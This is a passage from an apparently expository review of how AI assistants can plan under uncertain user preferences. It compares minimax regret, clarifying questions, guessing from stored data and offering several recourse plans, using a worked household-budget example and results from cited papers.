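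For plans with several steps, the assistant also has to imagine a person whose costs stay the same from one step to the next. Rigter and colleagues show that if the opponent can choose new costs at every step, the calculation overstates the regret and the plan may be too cautious. The assistant is then planning for somebody who is short of time at one step and averse to risk at the next. Finding the exact answer for fixed costs is often too slow, so Rigter and colleagues let the opponent change the costs only every few steps. Longer intervals give better plans but take more computation.

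The same calculation can show which questions are worth asking. Regan and Boutilier's planner asks yes-or-no questions about whether an action's value is above some number, and each answer halves the range of possible values. One version asks about the action with the widest range, while the other prioritizes actions that matter to the current plan or to the opponent's best alternative. In 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown values each, the second version found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. It removed only about a third of the initial uncertainty, because most of the uncertainty didn't affect the choice of policy. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, it reduced the regret almost to zero after asking about only 12 percent of the 900 unknown values.

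Even 50 questions would be far too many for a chat about a household budget, and all the answers came from simulated users. But the planner has a policy to propose before the first answer and after each one, so it can stop as soon as the largest regret is small enough. In the running example, a question about time reduces the largest regret from 4 to 0 whatever the answer, while a question about risk might reduce it only to 3.

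The guarantee covers only the plans the assistant has compared. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), a paper on setting priorities for heart transplants, warns that a limit on regret for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another, and that low regret doesn't show that the system has learned what people value. Suppose moving and refinancing turn out to be unavailable. Evening shifts and small cuts have the same costs as before, but each plan now has a largest regret of 4, so the cuts are no longer the minimax-regret choice over evening shifts. The assistant has to redo the calculation whenever the list of plans changes.

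### Planning for the worst cost that remains possible

A method from algorithmic recourse asks a few questions and then hedges over whatever is still unknown. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation*, write the cost of moving from the current profile x₀ to a new profile x as

cost(x) = (x − x₀)ᵀ A (x − x₀).

The matrix A describes how burdensome one person finds different changes. Its diagonal entries measure the burden of each change, and the other entries measure how much harder or easier two changes become when the person makes them together. Because A is unknown, the system starts with a large set of possible matrices.

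In each round, it shows the person two profiles that would get approval and asks which they would rather work towards. If they prefer the first, the system discards every matrix that makes the first clearly more costly than the second. To learn as much as possible, it picks a pair whose answer will cut the remaining set close to its centre. In practice this usually means two options that seem about equally costly so far. The system can also tolerate a fixed share of contradictory answers, since people are not always consistent. Finally, it looks for the plan that solves

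min over plans of (max over remaining A of the plan's cost).

If the user has answered no questions, the worst matrix in the set makes every change equally costly, so for a single step the formula reduces to the plain distance that earlier recourse methods used. The hedge becomes specific to the user only through their answers.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the approach with simulated applicants. After five questions, it found sequences of steps with a lower cost than those of a standard method in all four datasets. The cost was about a third lower on bank marketing data (0.82 against 1.20), a fifth lower on German credit data and only about 5 percent lower on student data. In these simulations, planning for the worst remaining matrix made the paths only slightly longer than planning for the central one, for instance 4.14 against 3.96 on the German data. But the method minimises the worst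 cost and not the worst regret, so it has the weakness described above, that a person for whom every plan is hard can determine what everybody else gets.

### When a guess beats a question

Park and colleagues ask when a system can serve its users well by guessing. In their model, a user has n yes-or-no preferences that the request leaves open. Users fall into two groups with opposite tastes, and a user belongs to group 0 with probability α and to group 1 otherwise. Members of group 0 start with a "no" on every feature and members of group 1 with a "yes", and each preference then flips with probability p, which is below one half. For a trip, the groups might be travellers on a tight budget and travellers who want luxury, and p is the chance that a traveller differs from their group's starting preference on a given activity.

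The assistant knows α and p but not the user's group. It can ask about k of the features, and then it guesses the rest. If B of the guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

U = n − k − B.

Each question lowers the user's utility by as much as a correct feature raises it. Asking about a feature therefore helps only if the answer reveals something about other features. An assistant that asked about every feature would get them all right, but the user's utility would be zero.

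Suppose the groups are equally large. Without a question, half of the guesses are wrong on average and the expected utility is n/2. With one question, the assistant guesses that the other features match the answer. Each guess is right if both features are typical of the user's group or both are exceptions, which has probability (1 − p)² + p². The expected utility is then

(n − 1) × (1 − 2p(1 − p)).

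With ten features and p = 0.1, asking one question raises expected utility from 5 to about 7.4. At p = 0.4, asking lowers it to about 4.7, because the answer is such weak evidence of the user's other preferences. At p = 1/3, asking makes no difference to expected utility. Park and colleagues show that with any number of features above two, asking one question is best at some values of p and asking none is best at others.

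Asking more than one question can be worthwhile when there are many features and the groups are moderately unequal. With 30 features, a 70–30 split and p = 0.25, the expected utility is 18.0 with no questions, 18.1 with one and about 18.6 with two. A third question lowers it to 18.1.

### Who loses when the assistant guesses

Small minorities do badly in this model, because the assistant has no reason to ask about them. If p is zero, guessing the majority's tastes gives an average utility of αn, and one question gives n − 1. The question pays only if

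n × (1 − α) > 1,

which means that the minority's share times the number of features has to exceed the cost of a question. With six features, a group that makes up a tenth of users falls short of this. A higher p only makes it harder to learn which group someone is in, so it is best on average never to ask. When p is zero, majority users then get everything they want and minority users get nothing.

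Even if the assistant asks, the answer may not change its plan. Suppose the minority is 10 percent of users and p, the chance that a user gives the other group's usual answer, is 0.2. Out of 100 users, 8 members of the minority will give the minority's usual answer, but so will 18 members of the majority, so the assistant's best guess is still that a user who gives that answer belongs to the majority. A traveller on a tight budget who turns down one expensive restaurant could still get an expensive itinerary.

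All of this follows from maximising the average, even when the assistant has no prejudice and its probabilities are correct. In the model, the worst result for a minority user is a set of wrong guesses, but a real person might get a plan they cannot follow.

### When inequality makes hedging worthwhile

As long as the assistant maximises average utility, hedging never helps in Park and colleagues' model. The assistant should work out which group the user probably belongs to and guess that group's tastes on every remaining feature. To see what changes when inequality matters, they use a standard measure of welfare,

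W = 1/(1 − γ) × E[Σ U^(1 − γ)],

where the sum runs over users. At γ = 0 this is total utility. As γ increases, the worst-off users count for more, and as it goes to infinity only they count.

An invented case has ten features, a 60–40 split, p = 0 and no chance to ask. Setting γ to 0.5 means averaging the square roots of people's utilities.

| Features guessed to suit the majority | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average utility | Average square root |
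|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 1.90 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 5.4 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 2.24 |

Catering entirely to the majority gives the highest average utility but the lowest average square root of utility, because on the second measure losing everything hurts the minority more than a few extra features help the majority. The best plan on that measure still leans towards the larger group rather than splitting evenly. When Park and colleagues let the assistant ask some questions first, this compromise also shifts with each answer, whereas an assistant that maximises average utility may make the same guesses after quite different answers.

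Small cuts also become the best plan in the running example if heavy burdens get extra weight. For instance, if the assistant squares each burden before averaging, small cuts score 25.0, refinancing 32.8, evening shifts 33.6 and the flat 36.0, where lower is better. An assistant can therefore use its probabilities to justify a hedged plan, without adopting minimax regret.

An assistant could also hedge by choosing between plans at random, and Rigter and colleagues note that minimax regret sometimes requires this. If it tossed a coin between evening shifts and the flat, its largest expected regret would be 4, the same as for small cuts. But each person carries out only one plan, so half of those short of time would still get the shifts and a regret of 8. Park and colleagues measure welfare by what people actually end up with, and prove that by this measure a random answer is never better than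 the best fixed one.

If p is small, an assistant that cares more about inequality at first asks more questions, since the answers help it to serve the minority. But as γ keeps growing, the best number of questions falls again, and for p = 0.1 it returns to zero with either 10 or 25 features. However many questions the assistant asks, it may guess wrong on every remaining feature for a user with unusual tastes, and that user's utility is then zero. When only the worst-off count, the assistant should make this outcome as rare as possible. Nine guesses are less likely to all be wrong than five, so the assistant should leave more features to guess.

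This fall depends on each question subtracting a lot from a person's utility. Park and colleagues also tested the idea on a dataset in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They treated each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked, and the system tried to predict all ten. Each question subtracted 0.3 from a person's utility, and each correct prediction added 1. With no concern for inequality, the best number of questions was 4. It rose to 9 at γ = 5 and to all 10 at γ = 10. It never fell, because someone who answers all ten questions still has a utility of 10 − 3 = 7.

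The system in this experiment always filled the gaps with the most likely preferences, so the result doesn't show that asking questions is better than hedging. The experiment was set up so that everyone likes exactly two of the ten kinds of sushi. A system that asked nothing and predicted "not liked" for all ten would therefore make two mistakes per person and score 8 for everybody. That is higher than the 7 from asking everything, and just as equal across people, but the predictions would be useless to anyone who wanted to order sushi.

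The model also simplifies by assuming that there are only two groups of users, that the assistant knows exactly how common each group is, and that every user finds questions equally burdensome. A real assistant may be wrong about the typical user, and then even the plan it chooses to suit the majority may suit few people.

### Whether a compromise pleases anybody

The sushi example points to a common complaint that hedged plans protect the assistant from blame and give everyone something mediocre. In the running example, small cuts are nobody's favourite. People who are short of time would rather move, and everyone else would rather work evenings.

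Sometimes the complaint is right. Suppose small cuts cost everyone 8 instead of 5. Their largest regret would be 7, still lower than the 8 of every other plan, so minimax regret would still select them. The assistant would propose a plan that everyone finds very hard, raising the expected cost from 4.4 to 8 to reduce the largest regret by 1. With the original numbers, hedging raises the expected cost by 0.6 and halves the largest regret, which seems a good trade. An assistant that hedges should check both the expected cost and the largest regret before following the rule.

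Some choices also have no useful compromise. A holiday can combine museums with restaurants, but somebody who has to live near one of two jobs gains nothing from a flat halfway between them. Hedging works best when a plan has many separate parts, or when its steps can be ordered to leave room to change course. For example, the assistant could suggest cancelling subscriptions this month and looking at cheaper flats without giving notice yet. This plan is a small burden under any profile, and the person may discover that they mind moving less than they expected.

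Where a useful compromise exists, it gives most users a worse plan than they would otherwise get, but it spares a minority a very bad one. Someone in the majority may find small spending cuts mildly disappointing, but a parent who signs up for shifts they can't sustain loses more.

### Guessing from stored data

An assistant can also make better guesses by using what it already knows about its users. Madaan and Bedathur (2026), in *Follow the Herd*, infer the cost of a change from records of what people in similar positions did next. Their formula is

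cost(x given x_prev) ∝ −log P(x given x_prev),

where x_prev is the person's current situation and x the next one. If half of the people in some position take extra shifts and a twentieth move house, shifts have a cost of 0.7 and moving a cost of 3.0. A model trained on the records then searches for common next steps that lead to approval. For a 29-year-old software developer whom the lender had refused, it suggested in effect another year in the same job, by which time their savings would be higher. A rival method suggested becoming a scientist with more education, without getting any older.

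On artificial loan data, the plans had an average cost of 1.25, compared with 68.5 for the best rival. Most of this gap probably comes from the scoring rule, which adds 100 points to any plan in which the applicant does not age. The method learns from the records that people age and that their race doesn't change, so a programmer doesn't have to specify this. But it also treats common actions as easy for everyone in the same position. If few people move because most have children at a local school, the method will treat moving as hard even for someone who has no children and would gladly go.

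A person's own history is more informative. In *iPrefBench* (2026), Ning, Cheng and colleagues gave AI agents 130 vague requests to carry out on a simulated phone, such as booking the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The agents could infer some of the missing details, such as the restaurant, from past activity, but could learn others, such as the number of guests, only by asking. When one model, Qwen3.8-27B, had the 50 most relevant past events, the share of inferable choices it got right rose from 35 to 63 percent, but its results on the other details barely changed. As it saw more history, it also asked for less of what it needed, and the share of those details it obtained fell from 33.6 to 21.2 percent.

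The agents often failed to notice that there was anything to guess. When asked to book a round trip without being given dates, one accepted the dates the app had filled in. Even Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven agents, completed only 47.7 percent of tasks correctly, though it carried out 91.6 percent of the required actions. The benchmark makes guessing somewhat hard, because its designers chose values that differed from the app's defaults where they could. In ordinary use, the default will often be right. The agents also did worse when the user's habits had recently changed, which matters for cost profiles. For example, a year of evening gym visits is weak evidence of how someone who has just had a child now spends their evenings.

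An assistant can also apply stored preferences to decisions where they don't belong. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models notes about a user and then asked them for advice on everyday decisions. A note that the user preferred short, simple answers raised the share of answers missing a critical fact from 16 to 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 4 to 14 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5. Most of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing. On questions that depend on the user's own priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy, Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38 percent of answers with the note, and almost never without it.

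Notes that the models wrote themselves had a smaller effect. After users mentioned in an unrelated chat that they were anxious and hopeless with numbers, four of the five models left out critical facts more often in later advice. But when Cahyono compared these results with those from the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

One remedy is to store what the evidence supports and where it applies. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory that stores beliefs about the user's preferences, circumstances and constraints, each with its evidence, its scope and whether it still holds. The agent chooses the action with the lowest expected loss given those beliefs. If a user has repeatedly rejected one brand of wine, the system records that and avoids the brand when they next ask for a bottle without naming one. For a budget plan, storing "couldn't work evenings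 last spring" is safer than storing "dislikes evening work", because the assistant can see that the first may be out of date.

Plans based on stored data can also reveal that data to others. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had assistants handle routine messages, such as hotel bookings, for users whose stored records pointed to a health condition, a religion or money trouble. When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named the sensitive fact in less than 1 percent of cases, but in 16 to 25 percent, another model that read only the messages could work it out within three guesses. For a user with diabetes, an assistant might request a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. It could meet the same need by asking whether the room has a refrigerator, without mentioning the medical supplies.

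## The case for offering several plans

When an assistant offers several plans, only one of them has to suit the user, who can ignore the rest, whereas a single plan would have to suit any user the assistant might be talking to. The assistant can include one plan for people who are short of time and another for people who are attached to their home, without asking which description fits the user.

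The expected minimum cost of a set S measures how well this works:

EMC(S) = Σ P(u) × min over p in S of C(p, u), summed over all profiles u.

Each person takes the plan in the set with the lowest cost to them, and the formula averages these costs over people. Suppose the assistant in the running example offers evening shifts and a cheaper flat. People short of time move, at a cost of 1. People attached to their home take the shifts, also at a cost of 1, and risk-averse people take the shifts at a cost of 2. The expected minimum cost is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

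| Pair of plans | Short of time (0.4) | Attached to home (0.4) | Averse to risk (0.2) | Expected minimum cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: shifts, flat | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| A and C: shifts, refinancing | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| A and D: shifts, small cuts | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| B and C: flat, refinancing | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 3 |
| B and D: flat, small cuts | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3.2 | 4 |
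| C and D: refinancing, small cuts | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.2 | 3 |

The first pair has an expected cost of 1.2, compared with 4.4 for the best single plan. An assistant that knew the person's profile could do no better, because the pair contains the best plan for everybody. The pair also has the smallest maximum regret, so the two rules that disagreed about single plans agree about pairs. Small cuts were attractive only as a compromise, which this pair makes unnecessary.

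A plan that some people cannot carry out also does less harm in a set than on its own. If some of the people who are short of time cannot work evenings at all, the pair's cost is still 1.2, because those people were going to move anyway. The cost becomes infinite only if somebody can carry out neither plan.

Asking about time first gave a total of 2.2, including the burden of answering. Proposing the shifts gave 1.6, provided that everyone short of time objected. Offering both plans gives 1.2 plus the burden of reading and comparing a second plan, so it is the best of the three if that burden is below 0.4. It also doesn't rely on users to object, because they can already see the alternative.

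Longer lists are harder to justify because they take more reading and can overwhelm people. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) studies this trade-off using scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks are available. Listing everything is reliable, but it takes more effort as the menu grows. Asking what the customer wants may allow a shorter answer.

### Different actions or different people

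Refinancing a loan involves paperwork with a bank, while making small cuts involves daily habits, so the two plans have no action in common. Yet offering both gives an expected minimum cost of 4.2, barely better than the 4.4 from offering evening shifts alone. Neither plan is the best for anybody, and both are about as hard for people who are short of time as for people who are attached to their home. A set of plans can therefore contain very different actions and still cover few cost profiles well.

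The best-known method for producing several recourse plans rewards differences between actions. In Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, the method, called DiCE, searches for counterfactuals. These are hypothetical versions of the applicant that the lender's model would approve, and the changes needed to become one of them make up a plan. DiCE looks for k counterfactuals c₁ to c_k that minimise

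(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × det(K).

The first term penalises counterfactuals that the model would still refuse, and the second penalises those far from the applicant's current features x. The third rewards variety. K is a matrix with entries 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), so its determinant grows as the counterfactuals move apart. For two plans at distance d, it is

det(K) = 1 − 1/(1 + d)²,

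which is 0 for identical plans and approaches 1 for very different ones. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much closeness and variety count.

Mothilal and colleagues wanted variety to raise the chance that the user can act on at least one option, which is much the same reason for wanting a low expected minimum cost. But their formula cannot distinguish a good pair from a bad one in the running example. If we describe the person by four yes-or-no features (works evenings, lives in a cheaper flat, has refinanced, has cut spending), DiCE measures distance as the share of features that differ. Any two of the four plans differ on two features, so d is 0.5 and every pair scores 1 − 1/1.5² = 0.56. Each plan also changes exactly one feature, so all are equally close to the person's current situation. DiCE would therefore rate the pair that costs 1.2 and the pair that costs 4.2 equally. Users can give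 it their own weights and limits, but then somebody has to ask for them.

DiCE's varied sets also show how a model makes its decisions and can reveal bias, for instance when the suggested changes include race. In *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 33 methods that return several counterfactuals, 24 of which seek variety in feature values, as DiCE does. They argue that this kind of variety may help someone debugging a model but does not directly meet a need of the person who wants advice.

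In research on recommender systems, Price and Messinger (2005), in *Optimal Recommendation Sets*, chose the set that maximises the expected value of the option the user picks, leaving the user to resolve the remaining uncertainty. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, say that a useful shortlist contains options that people with a wide range of likely preferences would value highly. They contrast this with systems that seek variety in product attributes.

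They also warn against simply listing the options with the best individual scores. Suppose the assistant finds a fifth plan, evening deliveries, which costs 9, 1 and 3 for the three profiles, or 4.6 on average. The two plans with the lowest expected costs are now shifts and deliveries. But deliveries don't cost less than shifts for any profile, so offering both has an expected minimum cost of 4.4, the same as offering shifts alone.

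Finding the best set exactly can take a long time when there are many options. A simpler method starts with the best single option and repeatedly adds whichever one improves the set most. This gives good results because an option improves the set less as the set grows. With 506 products, Viappiani and Boutilier needed two days to find the best set exactly and under a second with the simpler method. In the running example, the simpler method picks the shifts and then the flat, which is the best pair.

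### How much variety a good set needs

When a set of plans is meant to cover a user's likely preferences, variety is only a side effect, and a good set sometimes has little variety. In *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) examine a viewer who wants a romance with probability 0.7 and an action film with probability 0.3. Films in the genre the viewer wants vary in value, and the others are worth nothing. A service that adds up the expected value of every film on the list should recommend only romances. But the viewer can watch only one film tonight. If the service therefore counts only the best film on the list, each extra romance adds less than the one before, and a long list should be about 70 percent romance and 30 percent action.

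With a short list, however, two options of the same kind can be better than one of each. In the same model, if values are drawn from an exponential distribution, the best of two romances has an expected value 1.5 times that of one. Two romances are worth 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, while one film of each genre is worth 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0. The best list includes an action film only when it has room for at least three films. Similarly, if an assistant is fairly sure that someone could take on extra work but doesn't know which job would fit, it may do better to suggest two jobs than a job and a flat.

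Peng and colleagues also find cases where a long list should have more of the types of option that are less likely to work. If a type succeeds with probability q for somebody who wants it, its share of the list should be proportional to 1/log(1/(1 − q)). Suppose extra jobs work out 90 percent of the time for people who want one and flats work out 50 percent of the time. The list should then have about 3.3 times as many flats as jobs, even if equally many people want each, because one or two jobs are nearly certain to be enough.

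### Searching with sampled cost profiles

Yadav and colleagues applied this idea to algorithmic recourse and named the objective expected minimum cost. They use 1,000 computer-generated cost functions instead of a short list of profiles. For each function, a program randomly picks which features the imagined person can change and assigns infinite cost to changing any others. It then randomly divides a preference score of 1 among the changeable features.

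The cost of a change combines two measures. One counts steps, so going from a high-school diploma to a master's degree takes two, with a bachelor's degree in between. The other counts percentiles, as Ustun and colleagues did. Apart from some random noise, the cost of changing feature f is

(1 − p_f) × (α × steps + (1 − α) × percentiles),

where both measures run from 0 to 1, p_f is the person's preference score for that feature, and α is a random weight that differs from person to person. Features with no natural order, such as type of occupation, get a random base cost instead. The expected minimum cost of a set is then the average, over the 1,000 samples, of the cost of its cheapest plan.

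The search starts with ten plans, each a random variation on the applicant's current features. In each round, it changes two features in each plan to produce ten new candidates. It then calculates how much replacing each current plan with each candidate would lower the expected minimum cost, and makes the swaps that help. One good candidate can therefore enter the set even if the other nine are useless. Yadav and colleagues prove that the expected minimum cost never rises between rounds. A second version divides the available computation among several searches with different starting sets and keeps the best result.

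The tests used US census records from 1994, where a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and criminal records from Broward County, Florida, where a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Each simulated person had a cost function that was hidden from the search. A person counted as satisfied if at least one of the ten plans had a cost below 1, the cost of a single change of maximum difficulty.

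| Method | Census: satisfied | Census: at least one possible plan | Criminal records: satisfied | Criminal records: at least one possible plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 2.5% | 8.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Random search | 6.3% | 31.8% | 30.0% | 39.2% |
| Method of Ustun and colleagues | 49.9% | 56.9% | 65.8% | 66.6% |
| Expected minimum cost, one search | 72.6% | 76.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Expected minimum cost, several searches | 75.8% | 79.2% | 83.7% | 83.7% |

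The new method beat the strongest earlier one by 25.9 percentage points on the census data and 17.9 on the criminal records. DiCE did badly partly because its census plans changed about half of the features, so they nearly always included one that the simulated person could not change. The new method's plans changed fewer than a quarter of the features.

A further experiment gives a cleaner comparison because it kept the same basic search and varied only the objective. Rewarding variety in features satisfied nobody. Rewarding closeness to the person's current features satisfied 9.7 percent of people, rewarding changes to fewer features satisfied 10.1 percent, and minimising expected minimum cost satisfied 49.8 percent. The swapping procedure raised this last figure to 68.8 percent. Variety alone is clearly a poor guide, although DiCE never uses it alone.

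Offering three to ten plans gave most of the benefit, and sampling 20 cost functions worked almost as well as sampling 1,000.

These results overstate the method's performance in one respect, because the same program generated both the sampled cost functions and the hidden ones used to test the plans. A low cost in this system also doesn't guarantee sensible advice. One simulated 45-year-old woman worked 32 hours a week. Her options included working 70 hours, at a cost of 0.695, and recording a capital loss, at a cost of 0.071. The capital loss was the lowest-cost plan, but nobody would recommend losing money on an investment to look like a high earner. Some of the people counted as satisfied may have received plans like this.

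### Wrong priors, fairness and human judges

Yadav and colleagues tested what happens when the prior is wrong. They sampled cost functions that counted only percentiles and tested them on people who counted only steps, then did the reverse. About as many people were satisfied as before. In a second test, they gave simulated people 500 different combinations of changeable features and measured how far each was from the nearest combination in the sample. Satisfaction fell by only about three percentage points at the greatest distance.

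This is good evidence that the method tolerates errors in how it weights the features. But the simulated people in both tests still fit the sampling program's main assumptions, including that the costs of separate changes simply add up. Neither test included anyone for whom one step makes the next much easier or harder.

The fairness results have a similar limit, because the simulated preferences did not depend on gender or race. With several searches, the method satisfied 76.5 percent of women and 76.8 percent of men in the census data, compared with 53.8 and 47.4 percent for the method of Ustun and colleagues. The racial gap was larger, with 72.5 percent of non-white people and 77.6 percent of white people satisfied. In simulations by Budde and colleagues, constraints did differ between racial groups, and that difference alone produced gaps. A set of plans that covers every group in the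 prior equally well can still fail a group whose constraints the prior misrepresents.

Yadav and colleagues also asked people to compare the new method's recommendations with those of the strongest earlier method. They preferred the new method in 57 percent of cases and the earlier one in 25 percent, and had no preference in the rest. They considered 60 percent of the new method's recommendations reasonable, compared with 33 percent of the earlier method's.

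The judges were three undergraduate research assistants with a background in computer science. For each of 100 synthetic users, they read the user's features and preference scores, then decided as if they were that user. The scores came from the same system that the method uses to calculate costs. The comparison therefore shows that people who know someone's preferences tend to agree with the method's choices, but not that people with real jobs and debts would find a plan they could carry out.

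### What later work has added

Much later work on recourse still measures variety in features. *GradCFA* (2026) uses DiCE's determinant on the grounds that a broad range of options is more likely to include a suitable one. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) also optimises the determinant and suggests other distance-based measures as future work.

Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, take a different route. They model the probability p⁺(z) of each profile z among people whom the lender approves, then give more weight to profiles close to the applicant's current profile x:

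weight of z ∝ p⁺(z) × exp(−δ × size of the changes − ν × number of changes).

The method draws samples from this distribution, discards impossible ones, clusters the rest and offers the most central plan from each cluster, so the number of plans depends on the number of distinct clusters. This gives realistic and varied options without a separate reward for variety, but it still assigns the same costs to two applicants with the same file. That seems fixable, because the mathematics works for any cost that is a sum of costs for each feature, as in Yadav and colleagues. One could draw plans for many sampled cost functions and then choose the set with the lowest expected minimum cost.

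Researchers have developed both kinds of objective for language models. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a set for its success and, separately, for its variety, using whatever measure of variety the designer chooses. Such measures can have little to do with what users care about. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rated the variety of answers to mathematics problems and gave one model 0.2 out of 1, partly because that model's answers kept opening with the same phrases. An assistant rated this way could raise its score by rewording the same budget plan.

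*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) is closer to expected minimum cost. It scores each response on several goals, draws random weightings of those goals, and rates a set of responses by its best response under each weighting. The paper proves that an optimal set, if it is large enough, includes every response that is uniquely best under some weighting. If cost profiles replace weightings, only the shifts and the flat are uniquely best under some profile in the running example, so a third plan would add nothing.

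An assistant also has to come up with distinct plans. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) found that asking a model for several candidates in one answer, or one at a time with the earlier ones in view, gave more variety than drawing them independently, at similar quality. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that different models produce the best sets of answers to different open-ended questions. However, it scores a set by the total quality of its distinct answers, which suits a reader who uses all of them better than a person who will carry out one plan.

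*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) gives some evidence of how much users gain from getting the right answer out of a set. The paper estimates users' tastes from about 115,000 votes between pairs of answers, then simulates a system that chooses among answers from ten models. A system that knew only the prompt beat the best single model 54 percent of the time, and one that also knew the user's tastes won 65 percent of the time. A user who could pick their favourite without effort should do about as well as the second system, but reading ten answers is a lot of work. The votes also concern the accuracy and style of answers, and people may differ more, or less, in how hard they find a plan. When Fradkin and colleagues instead told one model about the user's tastes, it won 68 percent of the time on a smaller set of prompts. Offering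 a set is therefore most useful when the assistant doesn't know the user's tastes.

Scoring a set of plans only by its best option ignores the trouble of reading the others. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) studies a tutor that shows students two explanations at a time, and adds up how far each falls short of the best available one. In the running example, the pair made up of the shifts and the flat scores 6.8 on this measure, where lower is better. The shifts and the nearly identical evening deliveries score 6.6, so that pair ranks higher even though neither plan suits anyone short of time. This ranking may be sensible for students who have to read both explanations, but reading an unsuitable plan is usually a tiny burden compared with having no suitable one.

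### When the prior leaves someone out

If the assistant offers both the shifts and the flat, it needs the right list of profiles but not their exact probabilities. A three-point change in the probabilities was enough to change which single plan was best, but this pair includes the best plan for each of the three profiles, so it remains the best pair however common each profile is.

Suppose one person in ten is both short of time and attached to their home, perhaps a parent whose children go to a school nearby. Shifts and moving each cost them 9, refinancing costs 4 and small cuts cost 5. If the other profiles keep their proportions, offering only shifts and moving gives an expected minimum cost of 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.98. Adding refinancing lowers it to 1.48. But an assistant whose prior leaves out such people would calculate that a third plan is worth nothing, and would offer them two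 plans that they can hardly bear.

One precaution is to add a plan that does well under profiles the assistant considers unlikely. Another is to let people say that none of the plans suits them. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), which has language models answer several readings of an ambiguous question at once, recommends offering the readings as multiple-choice options with space for an open reply. It also points to an advantage over asking first, since the question-asking system it used for comparison sometimes failed because it asked about the wrong ambiguity. A parent who sees two unsuitable plans can at least tell that the assistant has misunderstood their situation.

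### When people pick the wrong plan

Yadav and colleagues assume that a rational user will choose the least costly option. If people instead pick the wrong plan from the shifts and the flat with probability e, the expected cost rises to

1.2 + 6.8e.

If one person in ten picks the wrong plan, the result is 1.88, still well below the 4.4 of proposing the shifts alone. The advantage disappears only when about 47 percent pick wrongly, which is close to choosing at random. Asking about time first gives a total of 2.2, which is lower than offering two plans once about 15 percent pick wrongly, even before counting the effort of reading a second plan. However, people can also give wrong answers to questions.

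Many mistakes will do less harm than this formula suggests. In one standard model of choice, which Viappiani and Boutilier analyse, people are most likely to confuse options that are almost equally good for them, in which case choosing the wrong one does little harm. They show that the most such errors can reduce the value of a set of options is small in practice.

People can only choose well if they can see how the plans differ. Laugel and colleagues argue that variety is of little use when plans differ in ways that users cannot observe, such as how typical a profile is of the lender's data. An assistant that offers the evening shifts and the move to the flat should therefore state how many evenings the work would take and how much the move would cost up front. These details won't help someone who consistently underestimates how tiring evening work would be. They would choose the shifts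 whenever the assistant offered them, and if it had asked about their time instead, they would probably have said they had plenty.

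## The case for learning from choices among plans

When an assistant offers several plans, it can also learn from which one the person picks. Suppose it offers evening shifts and a cheaper flat, and the person picks the flat. In the running example, only someone short of time would do that. The assistant therefore learns that the person is short of time without asking, and the person already has a plan to start on.

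The choice between these two plans and the question about time both lower the expected cost from 4.4 to 1.2, so each has a value of information of 3.2.

Asking and offering options therefore need not conflict. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved that, under fairly general conditions, an assistant can learn the most about a person without offering a set full of plans that the person doesn't want.

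### The best set of plans is also the best question

Their result is about sets of a fixed size, say k plans. Of all such sets, the one that maximises the expected utility of the person's selection is also the choice query with the highest value of information. In terms of costs, the set with the lowest expected minimum cost is also the best question. The fullest treatment is Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*. The result depends on three conditions:

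- The person picks whichever plan in the set is best for them.
- The person will carry out only one plan.
- The value of information counts only the improvement in the next recommendation. It ignores any help the answer gives in choosing later questions.

The prior can take any form, but the result treats it as correct. It also ignores the effort of reading the plans.

The table compares the six pairs in the running example, first as recommendations and then as questions.

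| Pair of plans | Expected cost if the person carries out their pick | Expected cost if the assistant uses the pick to choose any plan | Value as a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts, flat | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Shifts, refinancing | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Shifts, small cuts | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Flat, refinancing | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Flat, small cuts | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Refinancing, small cuts | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.8 |

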